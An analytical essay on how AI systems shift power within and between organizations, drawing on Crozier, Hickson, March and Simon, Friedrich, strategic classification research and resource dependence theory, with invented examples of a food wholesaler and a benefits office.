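Crozier, in *O Fenômeno Burocrático* (the Portuguese edition of his 1963 French book), describes three factories of a tobacco monopoly where rules covered almost everything. Employees got their posts by seniority, and supervisors could hardly reward or punish anyone. But no rule could determine when a machine would break down or how long the repair would take. The machines stopped often, partly because the raw material varied so much, and only the maintenance workers could repair them.

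The production workers, most of whom were women, lost time and money when machines broke down. If a machine stood idle for more than an hour and a half, they had to work harder to make up the lost output. After a longer stoppage, managers might send them to do unpopular jobs at lower pay, or reshuffle posts by seniority, which could break up teams. A machine operator therefore had reason to stay on friendly terms with her mechanic.

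The mechanics protected their position by making the plans and maintenance instructions disappear from the workshops. Crozier's researchers could not find written instructions in any of the three factories, although head office had them. New mechanics learned the settings slowly from older colleagues. Adjusting her own machine was the one thing a production worker could not do without causing lasting offence.

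The supervisors officially ran the workshops, but they could do nothing about the problem that mattered most to the workers. Fewer than half of the supervisors said they would join the monopoly again, compared with three quarters of the mechanics and production workers.

The production workers needed the mechanics for more than repairs. A strike was almost certain to succeed if the mechanics joined and unlikely to succeed otherwise, and the alliance between the two groups had won good conditions for both. The machine operators, who dealt with the mechanics every day, mostly complained about their workload, while production workers who had less contact with the mechanics criticized them more openly. Complaints were therefore a poor measure of the mechanics' power, because the workers most subject to it complained about them least.

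Crozier concluded that people have power if they control an uncertainty that matters to others and keep their own behaviour hard to predict. The strict rules made the mechanics more powerful because breakdowns were the only important uncertainty left. By the same reasoning, an AI system that made most of an organization's work predictable would give more power to whoever handled the rest. Crozier granted that nobody would have power over anybody if every problem had a single best solution, but he thought no real organization could reach that state.

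The monopoly partly created the uncertainty itself, since other factories in France and abroad handled comparable breakdowns much better. Groups can also prolong an uncertainty because they benefit from it. The sociologist Charles Perrow called this "distortion", according to Clark (1978), in *Theorising organisational power and politics*.

### The strategic contingencies theory

The British researcher David Hickson found Crozier's idea in a footnote in an American textbook. In 1968 he went to the University of Alberta and formed a team of five to make it testable, as he recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*. Their paper, *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971), traces power inside organizations to the division of labour between departments.

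In this theory, a contingency is something one department needs for its work and another department affects. It becomes strategic when the department controlling it is hard to replace and central to the organization. A department's power therefore depends on how well it copes with uncertainty, how hard it is to replace, and how central it is.

A department gains power by sparing other departments the trouble that uncertainty causes, not simply by facing uncertainty itself. It can do this in three ways. A mechanic who services a machine so that it doesn't break down is coping by prevention. One who warns that a worn belt will last about two more days is coping by information, because the workshop can plan around the repair. One who gets a stopped machine running before the operators lose any pay is coping by absorption.

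Substitutability is Emerson's concept of availability applied to departments. In *Strategic Contingencies and Power in Networks of Internationally Dispersed R&D Facilities*, Medcof (1997) describes it as the degree to which someone else, inside or outside the firm, could do the work at a similar cost.

A department's centrality depends on its pervasiveness, which is how many other departments it deals with in its work, and its immediacy, which is how quickly the organization's work would stop if the department stopped. A payroll office is highly pervasive but has low immediacy, because its absence does little harm until payday. A mechanic may serve only one workshop, but workers there notice within minutes if the mechanic is absent.

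Routinization lowers a department's power because other people can follow the procedure, which makes the department easier to replace. This explains why the mechanics wanted no manuals in the workshops. In *Rationalizing maintenance activities within French industry*, Chatzis describes how French industry tried to make maintenance more systematic after the war.

Clark criticizes the theory for not specifying how central or how hard to replace a department has to be, or how the variables combine. The theory can therefore suggest which of two departments is stronger, but not by how much.

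### Breweries, universities and clinics

Perrow asked people in twelve American industrial firms to rank their departments by power. Sales usually came first, which he explained by its role in dealing with unpredictable customers. But as Clark points out, the rankings show only what people believed about power, not how the sales departments got or used it.

Hickson's team studied small breweries and then packaging factories because they all had the same simple set of departments, which made them easy to compare. The results, published in 1974, covered 28 departments in seven companies. Coping with uncertainty was the variable most closely tied to power, followed by immediacy.

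Also in 1974, Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer reported on 29 departments at the University of Illinois. They measured power by interviewing department heads and counting seats on important committees. Departments that brought in more outside grants and contracts tended to have more power, and powerful departments got more of the scarcest resources, such as graduate fellowships. Grants reduce uncertainty about a university's budget, but they also pay for things. Medcof therefore replaces "coping with uncertainty" with "criticality", meaning how much the firm's success depends on the department's work.

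In 1988, Irit Cohen and Ran Lachman tested the theory in small health-service organizations, examining professional standing as a source of power alongside Hickson's variables. They chose this setting because doctors in a hospital or clinic might have power because they handle the most uncertain cases or just because they are doctors, and a study of breweries cannot separate the two explanations.

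Carol Saunders's *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power* (1990) offers the most useful refinement for AI. In her modified version of the theory, the effect of the other variables on power depends on how far a department controls what others need from it. Questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities only partially supported this version. But it is sensible to distinguish providing what others need from controlling it, because a data team may produce forecasts that everybody needs while using a system whose terms the supplier sets.

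The samples are small, and finding that powerful departments do important work doesn't show whether the power or the work came first. A department that is already powerful may take over important work, or persuade others that its work is important. The tests are therefore better evidence that power and control of uncertainty go together than that one produces the other.

### Passing on conclusions without the evidence

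James March and Herbert Simon described another source of influence in their book *Organizations* (1958). Uncertainty absorption occurs when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The people who receive it usually cannot check it, so they have to decide how far to trust its source, and they often go on to treat it as a fact. (Hickson's coping by absorption, despite the similar name, means dealing with trouble after it arrives.)

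Suppose the benefits system estimates a 55% chance that one applicant earns too much to qualify for help with rent, and a 99% chance for another. If the staff see both percentages, they will probably look again at the first file. If they see "likely ineligible" for both, they may not. If the system simply rejects both applicants, the staff never learn that the cases differed. The system is equally accurate under all three designs, but each one has it absorb more of the uncertainty than the last, which gives it more influence on what happens to the first applicant. Whoever designs the screen partly decides how much influence the system has.

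People gained power by handling an organization's uncertainty long before computers. Clark describes a study by Fred Goldner of a company's industrial relations department, which negotiated agreements with the unions. Its staff kept telling other managers not to take certain clauses literally, so managers couldn't rely on the written agreement alone, and the department controlled how people applied it. A data team can gain a similar position by explaining what a risk score of 72 means in practice.

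Trust in a source can also take the place of formal authority. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, models a company whose managers make separate decisions that have to fit together. A strategist can either control those decisions or announce a plan and rely on the managers to follow it. The more credible the strategist is, the less it gains from control. Gans assumes that AI is most credible where data are plentiful, so it would need the least formal authority in those areas. The model is a thought experiment about a much more advanced system and is not evidence of how managers behave, but its logic fits a forecasting program that everybody follows without being required to. Separately, a system may influence staff before it gives a judgement, because they adapt to the one they expect.

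### Applying the variables to AI

An AI system that forecasts demand copes with uncertainty by information. A bank's risk-scoring program does too, and it also copes by prevention if the bank uses it to turn away risky borrowers. A program that reroutes delivery vans after a road closes copes by absorption. A hospital triage program, which ranks waiting patients by urgency, scores high on immediacy because doctors need to know at once whom to see next, but it may still be easy to replace if experienced nurses can do the ranking themselves.

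An AI system turns specialists' judgement into a routine, so a loan officer with a rare feel for borrowers becomes easier to replace. But running the system creates new work that isn't routine, such as noticing when its forecasts have started to drift or explaining an odd score. In the tobacco factories, machines did much of the production, but the mechanics who repaired them had the power. If AI follows that pattern, the people who deal with the system's failures should gain power within the organization.

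In this invented example, a wholesaler sells fresh food to restaurants. Its sales department used to forecast each week's orders from conversations with customers, while a small data team wrote monthly reports. The wholesaler then bought an AI forecasting system, which the data team runs. Hickson and colleagues gave no formula, so the following is a simplification:

loss to others = weekly loss × (weeks needed for a replacement − weeks before the loss begins)

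The weekly loss reflects how much uncertainty the work removes and for how many departments. The number of weeks a replacement would take measures substitutability, and the number of weeks before the loss begins measures immediacy. The figures cover only forecasting because the sales department also matters for other reasons.

| Who stops contributing to forecasts | Weekly loss | Weeks for a replacement | Weeks before loss begins | Loss to others |
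|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales department, before AI | $50,000 | 13 | 1 | $600,000 |
| Data team, before AI | $5,000 | 6 | 4 | $10,000 |
| Sales department, with AI | $10,000 | 13 | 1 | $120,000 |
| Data team, with AI | $80,000 | 8 | 2 | $480,000 |
| Supplier of the system, with AI | $80,000 | 10 | 0 | $800,000 |

The sales department has lost most of its hold over the others, although it can still report things the system doesn't know, such as a restaurant's wedding bookings. The data team has gained almost all of its hold, and nobody in the sales department has become any worse at the job. (The last two losses overlap, because the data team and the supplier each control something that the same forecasts require.)

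A week without a forecast now costs the company $80,000 instead of $50,000, because the warehouse relies on the new forecasts and keeps less spare stock. The AI system has reduced the company's uncertainty about demand, but it has also made the company more dependent on whoever deals with that uncertainty.

The team's power also depends on whether it writes down what it knows. If it wrote instructions that allowed an outside analyst to take over in three weeks instead of eight, the loss would fall from $480,000 to $80,000. The team therefore has the same reason as the mechanics not to write them. If any competent analyst could run the system from the start, the team would gain little, and most of the new power would belong to the supplier.

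### Who gains in practice

New technology has shifted power inside organizations before. Marlene Burkhardt and Daniel Brass followed a US federal agency as it introduced a computer system, and reported in 1990 that early adopters gained more power than late adopters. The early adopters also became more central in the agency's networks, presumably because colleagues needed their help. The study measured power before and after the change, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than the brewery or university studies.

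Some companies have created groups that could gain from AI in the same way. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) quotes one person whose company put the three people most involved in AI developments on a special task force, and another who describes an AI office that checks in with every department. Such an office has pervasiveness, but it may not have power yet, because it might be asking departments for favours rather than giving them something valuable.

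Developers are often the dependent side while they are building a system. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* reports research by Arvind Karunakaran on developers who needed information from a company's experts. Karunakaran found that money alone did not get developers what they needed, and recommends that managers back developers with clear rules, such as a deadline for experts to answer their emails. NYU Stern's *AI Experiments Need Domain Experts* reaches a similar conclusion from a two-year field study of two American organizations. Useful tools required the experts' support, but the experts had to experiment on top of demanding workloads.

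An expert in that position has bargaining power, but perhaps only for a while, because the developers need the expert less once the system contains enough of what the expert knows. Experts who see this coming may decide to be unhelpful, so a slow project might reflect a struggle over power as much as any technical difficulty. The mechanics never faced this choice because nobody made them explain their settings. If the work keeps changing, though, the developers will have to keep coming back to the experts, who will keep some of their bargaining power.

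Managers often decide who gets new AI tools. In *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), designers of websites and apps said that management made most decisions about adopting AI, and that designers could comment only within preset limits. One designer had tried a tool over a weekend, but such experiments did not give designers a say in what the company adopted. If this is typical, managers can choose which department handles an uncertainty, and therefore which department gains power.

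Employees also bring in AI without waiting for their organization to decide. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) surveyed public-sector workers in four regions, and in every one more people used AI than said their organization had adopted it. The gap was widest in education in the European Union, where 86% used AI but only 22% said their organization had adopted it. Overall, reported adoption was 36% in the United Kingdom, 32% in the United States, 19% in the European Union and just over 50% in South Africa. Among departments, it was highest in technology and digital, at 66%.

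The two findings are compatible, since managers can control official purchases while staff use chatbots on their own. But when staff use chatbots privately, no department controls the tool, so none gains the position that the wholesaler's data team had. Individual users may gain power, as the early adopters at the federal agency did. A manager who reads a report may not know that a chatbot drew its conclusion from the evidence, and so cannot judge how far to trust that conclusion.

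AI may also weaken specialist departments by letting other people do part of their work. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) cites evidence, gathered inside firms, that heavy AI use widens the range of tasks workers perform. If a salesperson can draft a simple contract with AI, the legal department becomes easier to replace. A Computer Weekly opinion article predicts that specialists will lose control as others get acceptable results without them, and that the people closest to the work will have more say over what the company buys.

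This prediction probably holds for routine requests, but it is less convincing for the rest. The legal department would lose the simple contracts and keep the ones that go wrong, so it would deal with other departments less often, but on cases that nobody else could handle. Crozier's mechanics were powerful even though they handled only one such problem. Whether the lawyers gain or lose power overall depends on how often AI drafts lead to serious problems and whether anyone outside the department can fix them.

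Most of this evidence concerns who chooses AI tools, who uses them and whose help developers need. It shows where power could shift, and the older study of the federal agency makes it plausible that power does shift. A better test would measure each department's power before an AI system arrives and again a year or two later, and would compare departments that run the system with those that only receive its output.

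### Who decides what counts as strategic

The sociologist Stewart Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, objects that Hickson's theory describes managers' influence within a structure of power but never examines that structure. The theory can explain why the wholesaler's data team has become more powerful than the sales department, but not why the owner was able to give the system to the data team. The owner could move it to the purchasing department next month, and purchasing would gradually gain the hold over other departments that the data team has now.

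Formal authority is not always enough. The tobacco monopoly's head office had the maintenance instructions, but none reached the workshops, where the unions and production workers supported the mechanics. A three-person data team without such allies would find it much harder to resist its managers. Clegg's objection is therefore strongest where managers are free to reorganize the work, as they often are when a new system arrives.

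Someone also has to decide which uncertainties matter. Suppose the city judges the benefits office by how quickly it decides applications. The AI system then solves the office's most important problem, which makes the people who run the system important. If the city instead judged the office by how many eligible tenants received help, the most important uncertainty would be which rejections were wrong. An experienced caseworker who could find them would be hard to replace, even though the system and the applications would be the same. Applicants care most about wrong rejections, but they don't choose how the city measures success.

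Clark adds that Crozier, and to some extent Hickson and colleagues, treat managers as fairly neutral referees between departments. But managers have their own interests, and with AI they can build them into the system's settings. At the wholesaler, somebody has to set how the forecasting system weighs wasted food against missed orders. If waste counts for more, the sales department will have to apologize to restaurants for missed deliveries, and if missed orders count for more, the warehouse will have to throw out spoiled food. Either department might gain more from choosing that one setting than from running the whole system.

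## Changing behaviour in anticipation of how an AI will react

A benefits office's AI system can affect applicants before it decides anything about them. In one invented case, a tenant deposits cash from her sister in her bank account every month. She has heard that the system mistakes such deposits for undeclared income, so she asks her sister to buy her groceries instead. Nobody at the office told her to do this, and the change won't appear in her file.

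### Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions

People adjust their behaviour to the reaction they expect from someone, so that person can influence them without giving an order or making a threat. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions in 1937, and returned to it in 1963 in *Man and His Government*.

Friedrich's example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official who could name only one case in which public opinion had forced the office to change its policy, which seemed to show that the public had little influence. Friedrich replied that officials considered almost daily how the public and Parliament would react, and so avoided most of the policies they would have had to reverse. He reasoned that a group that has once made officials back down probably also influences many decisions that never need to be reversed. By the same logic,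 one much-discussed rejection over bank deposits might change how hundreds of tenants handle their money.

Researchers who look only for orders and refusals will miss this influence and may credit the wrong party with power. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) imagine a US president who sends Congress only the bills that most members will like. Congress passes them all, so the president looks powerful despite having adapted to Congress. Similarly, if a benefits office agrees to every small fee increase its supplier requests, the supplier may be powerful, or it may be requesting only what the office will accept. Researchers can't tell which from a record of who got their way. Knowing how well the office could manage if it refused would help, and this is what Emerson's theory examines.

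### Conforming to a wish that nobody has

Bachrach and Baratz also described misanticipated reactions, in which someone reluctantly does what they think another party wants, then finds that they misread the other party's wishes or that it never meant to punish disobedience. The tenant could make either mistake, since the system may ignore her deposits or may flag them only so that staff can ask about them.

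Her behaviour has changed in both cases, but it is hard to say who has power over her. Bachrach and Baratz would not call either case power without a threatened sanction. The office gains nothing from her new shopping arrangements and doesn't know about them. Nobody gains leverage from her mistake unless they discover and use it.

Such mistakes are probably common with AI systems. An applicant can ask a caseworker what to bring to an interview, but when a system gives only a verdict, without the uncertainty behind it, people have to guess what information it used.

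### When a change is worth its cost

Computer scientists study the same behaviour under the name strategic classification. In the usual model, which *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) traces to work by Hardt and others in 2016, a decision-maker chooses a rule for sorting people. Everyone sees the rule and wants the favourable verdict. People can change the features that the rule uses, at some cost, and a person does so if:

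value of the verdict after the change − value of the verdict without it > cost of the change

The decision-maker expects these changes, and tries to choose the rule that will make the fewest mistakes once people have reacted.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), which looks for a more realistic account of behaviour, calls this the rational model. It assumes that people know the rule, whereas the tenant has only a rumour. She may also be able to get help elsewhere. The following simplification adds both points:

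(p′ − p) × (v − a) > c

Here p is the chance of approval she expects if she changes nothing, and p′ is the chance she expects if she changes. Approval is worth v to her, a is the value of whatever she could get after a rejection, and c is what she loses by changing.

Suppose approval is worth $3,000 a year to her, and she thinks that keeping cash out of her account would raise her chances from 60% to 75%. If she has no other source of help, she expects to gain $450 from the change. That is more than the $300 she would lose in time and inconvenience, so she makes the change. If a charity would give her $2,000 after a rejection, she would expect to gain only $150 and would leave things as they are. The system is the same in both cases, but its influence on her depends on her alternatives and on her beliefs, which may be false.

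*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya that tested how people respond to such rules. An app recorded how participants used their phones, much as some lenders do to set credit limits. It offered them rewards of up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if it classified them as, for example, having a high income. People mostly changed what was easy to change. They altered their text messages more than their calls, and found outgoing messages and calls easier to alter than incoming ones.

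When the researchers revealed the details of the rule, standard algorithms predicted 23% less well on average. An algorithm that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change predicted only about 8% less well.

Some people in the experiment also misjudged what the formula would reward. According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), people who could see the formula tended to change their behaviour in the direction it rewarded, although their responses varied a lot. People who could not see it often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Keeping a rule secret therefore doesn't stop people from reacting to it, but it makes their reactions less accurate.

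### Measuring influence without an order

Strategic classification is one case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a platform whose published traffic forecasts alter the traffic. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this into a measure of how far a firm can steer people:

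P = the largest value, over all changes f that the firm could make, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

For each person u, z(u) is their current data and z_f(u) is what their data would be if the firm made change f. Suppose a video site could change its ranking in two ways. The first would lead three video makers to change the length of their videos by 0, 2 and 7 minutes, an average of 3. The second would lead to an average change of 1 minute. The site's performative power over video length is then 3 minutes, the larger of the two averages. Only the size of each change counts, so longer and shorter videos do not cancel out.

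This partly solves the measurement problem that Friedrich's rule creates. An investigator looks for changed behaviour instead of orders, and doesn't need to know what the firm wanted. Observing the effect of a single change is enough to establish a minimum.

A firm can also use the measure to judge whether trying to change people's behaviour is worthwhile. A firm with low performative power can do little better than predict people as they are, while one with high performative power can make them easier to predict, for example by rewarding video makers who always produce the same kind of video.

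But the measure also counts viewers who simply click on whatever appears at the top, without anticipating anything. It can also miss anticipation. The tenant changed her behaviour because of a rumour, though the office had changed nothing, so a study of how tenants respond to changes in the system would leave her out.

### Appearing analytical to an AI assessor

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies, with 13,342 participants, of how people behave when they expect an AI to judge them. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI assessor agreed more with statements such as "I would figure things out logically" and less with statements about going by feel.

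The table gives the results of the eight main studies. In the ranking tasks, participants ranked eight attributes by how well each described them. Four of the attributes were analytical, and the score is the sum of their ranks. It runs from 10 (most analytical) to 26 (least analytical), so 18 is neutral.

| Study | People | Measure | AI assessor | Human assessor | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
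| Pilot | 278 | Self-rating (higher = more analytical) | 4.41 | 4.02 | |
| 1 | 513 | Agreement with analytical statements | 6.00 | 5.59 | |
| 2 | 1,166 | Thinking or feeling (lower = more analytical) | 2.54 | 3.00 | |
| 3 | 1,138 | Agreement with analytical statements | 5.85 | 5.60 | No assessment: 5.42 |
| 4 | 1,789 | Ranking task | 16 | 18 | |
| 5a | 2,321 | Ranking task | 18 | 20 | AI, after doubting their own beliefs about it: 20 |
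| 5b | 2,370 | Ranking task | 19 | 20 | AI, after considering its intuitive abilities: 21 |
| 6 | 2,370 | Ranking task | 18 | 20 | AI first, then a human decides: 19 |

The differences are mostly small but all in the same direction, and four further studies found the same effect. People in Study 4 were competing for a real place in a research pool, so the effect also occurs outside imagined applications. In Study 3, people described themselves as more analytical when a human or an AI was assessing them than when nobody was, but the shift was more than twice as large with an AI.

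Studies 5a and 5b provide the best evidence about the cause. Participants expected an AI to value analytical traits over intuitive ones. After considering why they might be wrong about the AI's strengths, they no longer presented themselves as more analytical to an AI than to a human. Those who gave reasons why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition presented themselves as slightly less analytical to the AI. The effect therefore came largely from people's general beliefs about AI. Goergen and colleagues warn that these beliefs may be inaccurate, in which case many applicants are adapting to a preference that the assessor doesn't have.

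The effect could change who gets a job. If an employer in Study 3 had accepted everyone who scored above 6 for analytical approach, 27% of participants would have passed only under AI assessment. But that figure assumes a fixed pass mark. If the employer took the top ten candidates instead, and everyone had raised their score by a similar amount, the same ten would get in.

The evidence from actual hiring is weaker. In the pilot, the researchers advertised two otherwise identical jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, one with an AI assessor and one with a human, but could not fully randomize who saw which advert. They also surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. The more these applicants suspected that an algorithm was judging them, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.12.

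People may also work differently for an AI judge. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. People whose captions ChatGPT would judge wrote longer ones than people with a human judge (251 characters against 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds against 94). Their captions were worse for a given length, whether people or AI graded them. People with the AI judge were also almost twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers measured mainly by whether they pasted in text.

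Employers may accept these effects because AI assessment is cheap. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with AI, plus about a day of programming, compared with $6,480 with graduate students.

### Giving up a sure dollar

People can also change their behaviour because they think an AI has already predicted it. Naito and Shirado tested this in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (2026), using a version of Newcomb's paradox in which 1,305 people chose to take either Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed when people chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

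In the first study, 41 of 100 people still gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had supposedly filled Box B. In the second, with 601 people, 45% gave it up after reading about the AI and 42% after exchanging messages with it, compared with 15.3% with a random process. Across both studies, the AI story multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Giving it up reduced average earnings by 10.7% to 42.9% compared with always taking both boxes, depending on what Box B held.

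No AI predicted anything in these experiments, and participants had no information about how accurate the system was. Their belief that it could predict them was therefore enough to change their behaviour.

The reason the belief had this effect is less clear. Someone who treats their own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted could reasonably take only Box B if they thought the AI was right more than two thirds of the time. But participants estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who gave up the dollar did not give significantly higher estimates than those who kept it. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also feel drawn to act as they expect themselves to, which makes their choice feel partly settled.

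Predictions by human experts also have this effect. The third study gave 303 people short stories about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and an application for freelance work. They made the equivalent choice in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% with a prediction by an AI and 36.6% with one by a human expert. The expert's prediction therefore had more influence than the AI's, at least in stories. But few organizations could afford to have an expert predict what every customer will do, while they could easily tell every customer that an AI has done so.

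In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For half of them, the AI always "predicted" that they would take both boxes. More of them did so as the rounds went on, so the AI's apparent accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3% although its prediction never changed. Even in the last round, 30.6% left the dollar, twice the share under the random process. A company that checked its system's accuracy only after people had adapted to it could badly overestimate how well the system predicts.

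### Behaving well for a machine that is learning

People also change their behaviour when they expect an AI to learn from it. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The 213 participants in the first experiment each responded to 24 offers, half apparently from people and half from an AI. The researchers told about half of them that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $3 or less than the others did, but responded to fairer offers in much the same way.

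They might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later. But in a second experiment, people who expected to train an AI that only others would meet also rejected more unfair offers.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five similar studies. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again changed how they played when their play would train an AI, and they kept playing that way after the training ended.

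Participants in the 2023 experiment gave up very little money. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and less than a cent on average. The results show that many people will pay a little to make an AI fairer. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) leaves open whether people do this to follow a social norm or because they calculate their own advantage.

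In the usual model of strategic classification, the decision-maker sets a rule first and people adapt to it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows mathematically that a system which keeps retraining in response to people's behaviour can end up adapting to them instead. In one common type of model, both sides prefer this outcome. Such a system may appear to set the terms for the people it judges when it is really following them, like a president who sends Congress only popular bills.

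### Credit, benefits and search rankings

Outside the laboratory, people change their behaviour for scoring systems when money is at stake. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons for saving money in digital accounts. They also report that businesses spend many millions of dollars a year adjusting their websites to rank higher in search results. If people change their behaviour only when the gain exceeds the cost, these businesses must expect a better ranking to be worth at least what they spend on it.

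In public administration, the best examples predate modern AI. After local officials in Colombia learned the formula for deciding who qualified for a government programme, they or the applicants manipulated it on a scale equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In another case that Björkegren and colleagues cite, officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to seem poorer. An AI system that weighs hundreds of details would be harder to satisfy deliberately, but people would also have more details to worry about.

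Freelancers on online platforms often don't know what they are adapting to. *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) studied how they reacted to a rating algorithm whose criteria were hidden and changed unpredictably. Rahman's dissertation, *Invisible cages*, calls their response "superstitious reactivity", because they could never verify whether their adjustments had helped. The tenant who rearranged her shopping can't verify this either. If the office approves her application, she will probably conclude that her precaution worked and recommend it to her neighbours.

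### Pre-emptive power

In Friedrich's rule, people anticipate the reactions of the party that influences them. *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which the AI system anticipates people, as a fourth face of power. The political scientist Robert Dahl studied the first face, winning open decisions. Bachrach and Baratz added the second, controlling what comes up for decision, and Steven Lukes later added the third, shaping what people want.

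Tumin and Edelmann describe a process in which a system forecasts likely outcomes, ranks them by importance and recommends a response. It puts resources and rules in place in advance, then acts when certain conditions arise. They use the term "anticipatory influence" for the ability to shape other people's information, options and expectations. This influence becomes pre-emptive power only when the system can act on its forecasts, alone or with people. A forecast that automatically reorders a queue meets this condition, unlike one in a report that nobody has to read.

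Suppose the benefits office's system predicts which tenants will qualify for help with rent and invites only them to apply. A tenant it wrongly leaves out receives no rejection, so she has nothing to appeal and no reason to change her behaviour. The office would also find it hard to detect the system's mistakes, because it would have no applications from the people who were overlooked.

This is a serious worry, but it probably doesn't require a fourth face of power. Deciding who gets an invitation looks like control of what comes up for decision, which Bachrach and Baratz had already described. Tumin and Edelmann reply in effect that earlier theorists assumed human institutions working at human speed, while AI systems work continuously and much faster. That would make the older kind of power more effective and harder to notice, but not necessarily new. Their paper offers a framework for discussion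 and doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

Pre-emption and anticipated reactions can also combine. If tenants learned that the system sent invitations to people with steady bank balances, some would start keeping theirs steady. The office's forecasts would then come true partly because tenants had adapted to them.

### Does this influence require dependence?

In theory, people should adapt more when they have no alternative. Hardt and colleagues modelled a single firm whose customers can alter their data to get a better result, and found that customers would accept any burden up to the full value of the service. The firm's power fell when customers had outside options, and could fall to zero if two firms offered perfect substitutes, because customers would switch instead of adapting. Similarly, in the tenant's calculation, a charity's offer of $2,000 was enough to stop her changing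 anything.

The evidence from real people is thinner. Rahman found that freelancers' reactions varied with how much they depended on the platform for work. Goergen and colleagues' second study found hints that unemployed people adjusted more to an AI assessor than employed people did, and that retired people adjusted less. But those differences were only marginally significant, and anxiety about future job prospects, which should also reflect dependence, made no significant difference.

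Some of the experiments show that an AI system can change what people do even when they do not depend on it. People rejected unfair offers in order to train an AI that they would never meet. In the box experiments, Box B was already full or empty when people chose, so they needed nothing from the AI.

Dependence may still affect how much people are willing to give up for a favourable assessment from an AI. Describing oneself as logical on a form takes almost no effort, so even a slight preference for passing is enough to motivate it. Moving money between accounts, learning to write in a style that a screening program seems to favour, or turning down a friend's cash gift demands more, and people with good alternatives would have little reason to bother. Almost all of the experiments involve easy changes, so they can't show whether dependence matters for more demanding ones. A better test would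 give some applicants a second, independent assessor and others none, then measure how much time or money each group spent adapting.

The second assessor would have to be a real alternative. In Study 6 by Goergen and colleagues, people presented themselves as somewhat less analytical when a human made the final decision after an AI had assessed them, but they still had to pass the AI's assessment first. An applicant who can try ten employers has less choice than it seems if all ten use the same screening product. She will then repeat in every interview any habit she adopts because she believes, rightly or wrongly, that it improves her result with that product.

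## Companies and governments that control the AI others need

If ten employers screen applicants with the same product, the applicants have few alternatives, and the employers may also find it hard to leave the product's supplier. The supplier may rent its model from a developer, which runs the model in another company's data centre on chips from yet another company. Each of these companies has some power over everyone who needs what it provides, and so does any government that can tell these companies whom to serve.

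### Importance, discretion and alternatives

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied Emerson's equations to organizations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Their resource dependence theory starts from the fact that organizations can't produce everything they need and so must pay attention to whoever supplies the rest. As Jaquette summarizes it in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, an organization's dependence on a supplier grows with the importance of the resource, the supplier's discretion over who gets it and how they use it, and the lack of other suppliers.

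A resource's importance has two parts. Relative magnitude is its share of everything the organization buys or sells. Criticality is how hard it would be for the organization to function without it. Electricity is a small part of most offices' spending, but few offices could work for a day without it. AI software can also be critical while making up little of an organization's spending. The benefits office's fee may be so small a part of the city's budget that the council doesn't look at it until the supplier doubles the price.

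Emerson's two determinants of dependence leave out how much discretion the supplier has. Jaquette points out that an electricity company cannot simply refuse to sell to an organization, so its customers hardly depend on its goodwill. AI suppliers usually have more discretion. Their terms typically let them suspend an account, change a price or retire a model, and in most places no law obliges them to serve everyone who can pay.

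Pfeffer and Salancik also observed that there are several ways to control a resource. One party may own it, another may decide who gets access to it, and a third, such as a government, may make the rules for both.

One company or a few hold most of the market at every level of the AI supply chain. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in the developer Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the business market for access to language models. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29% of the cloud computing market in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

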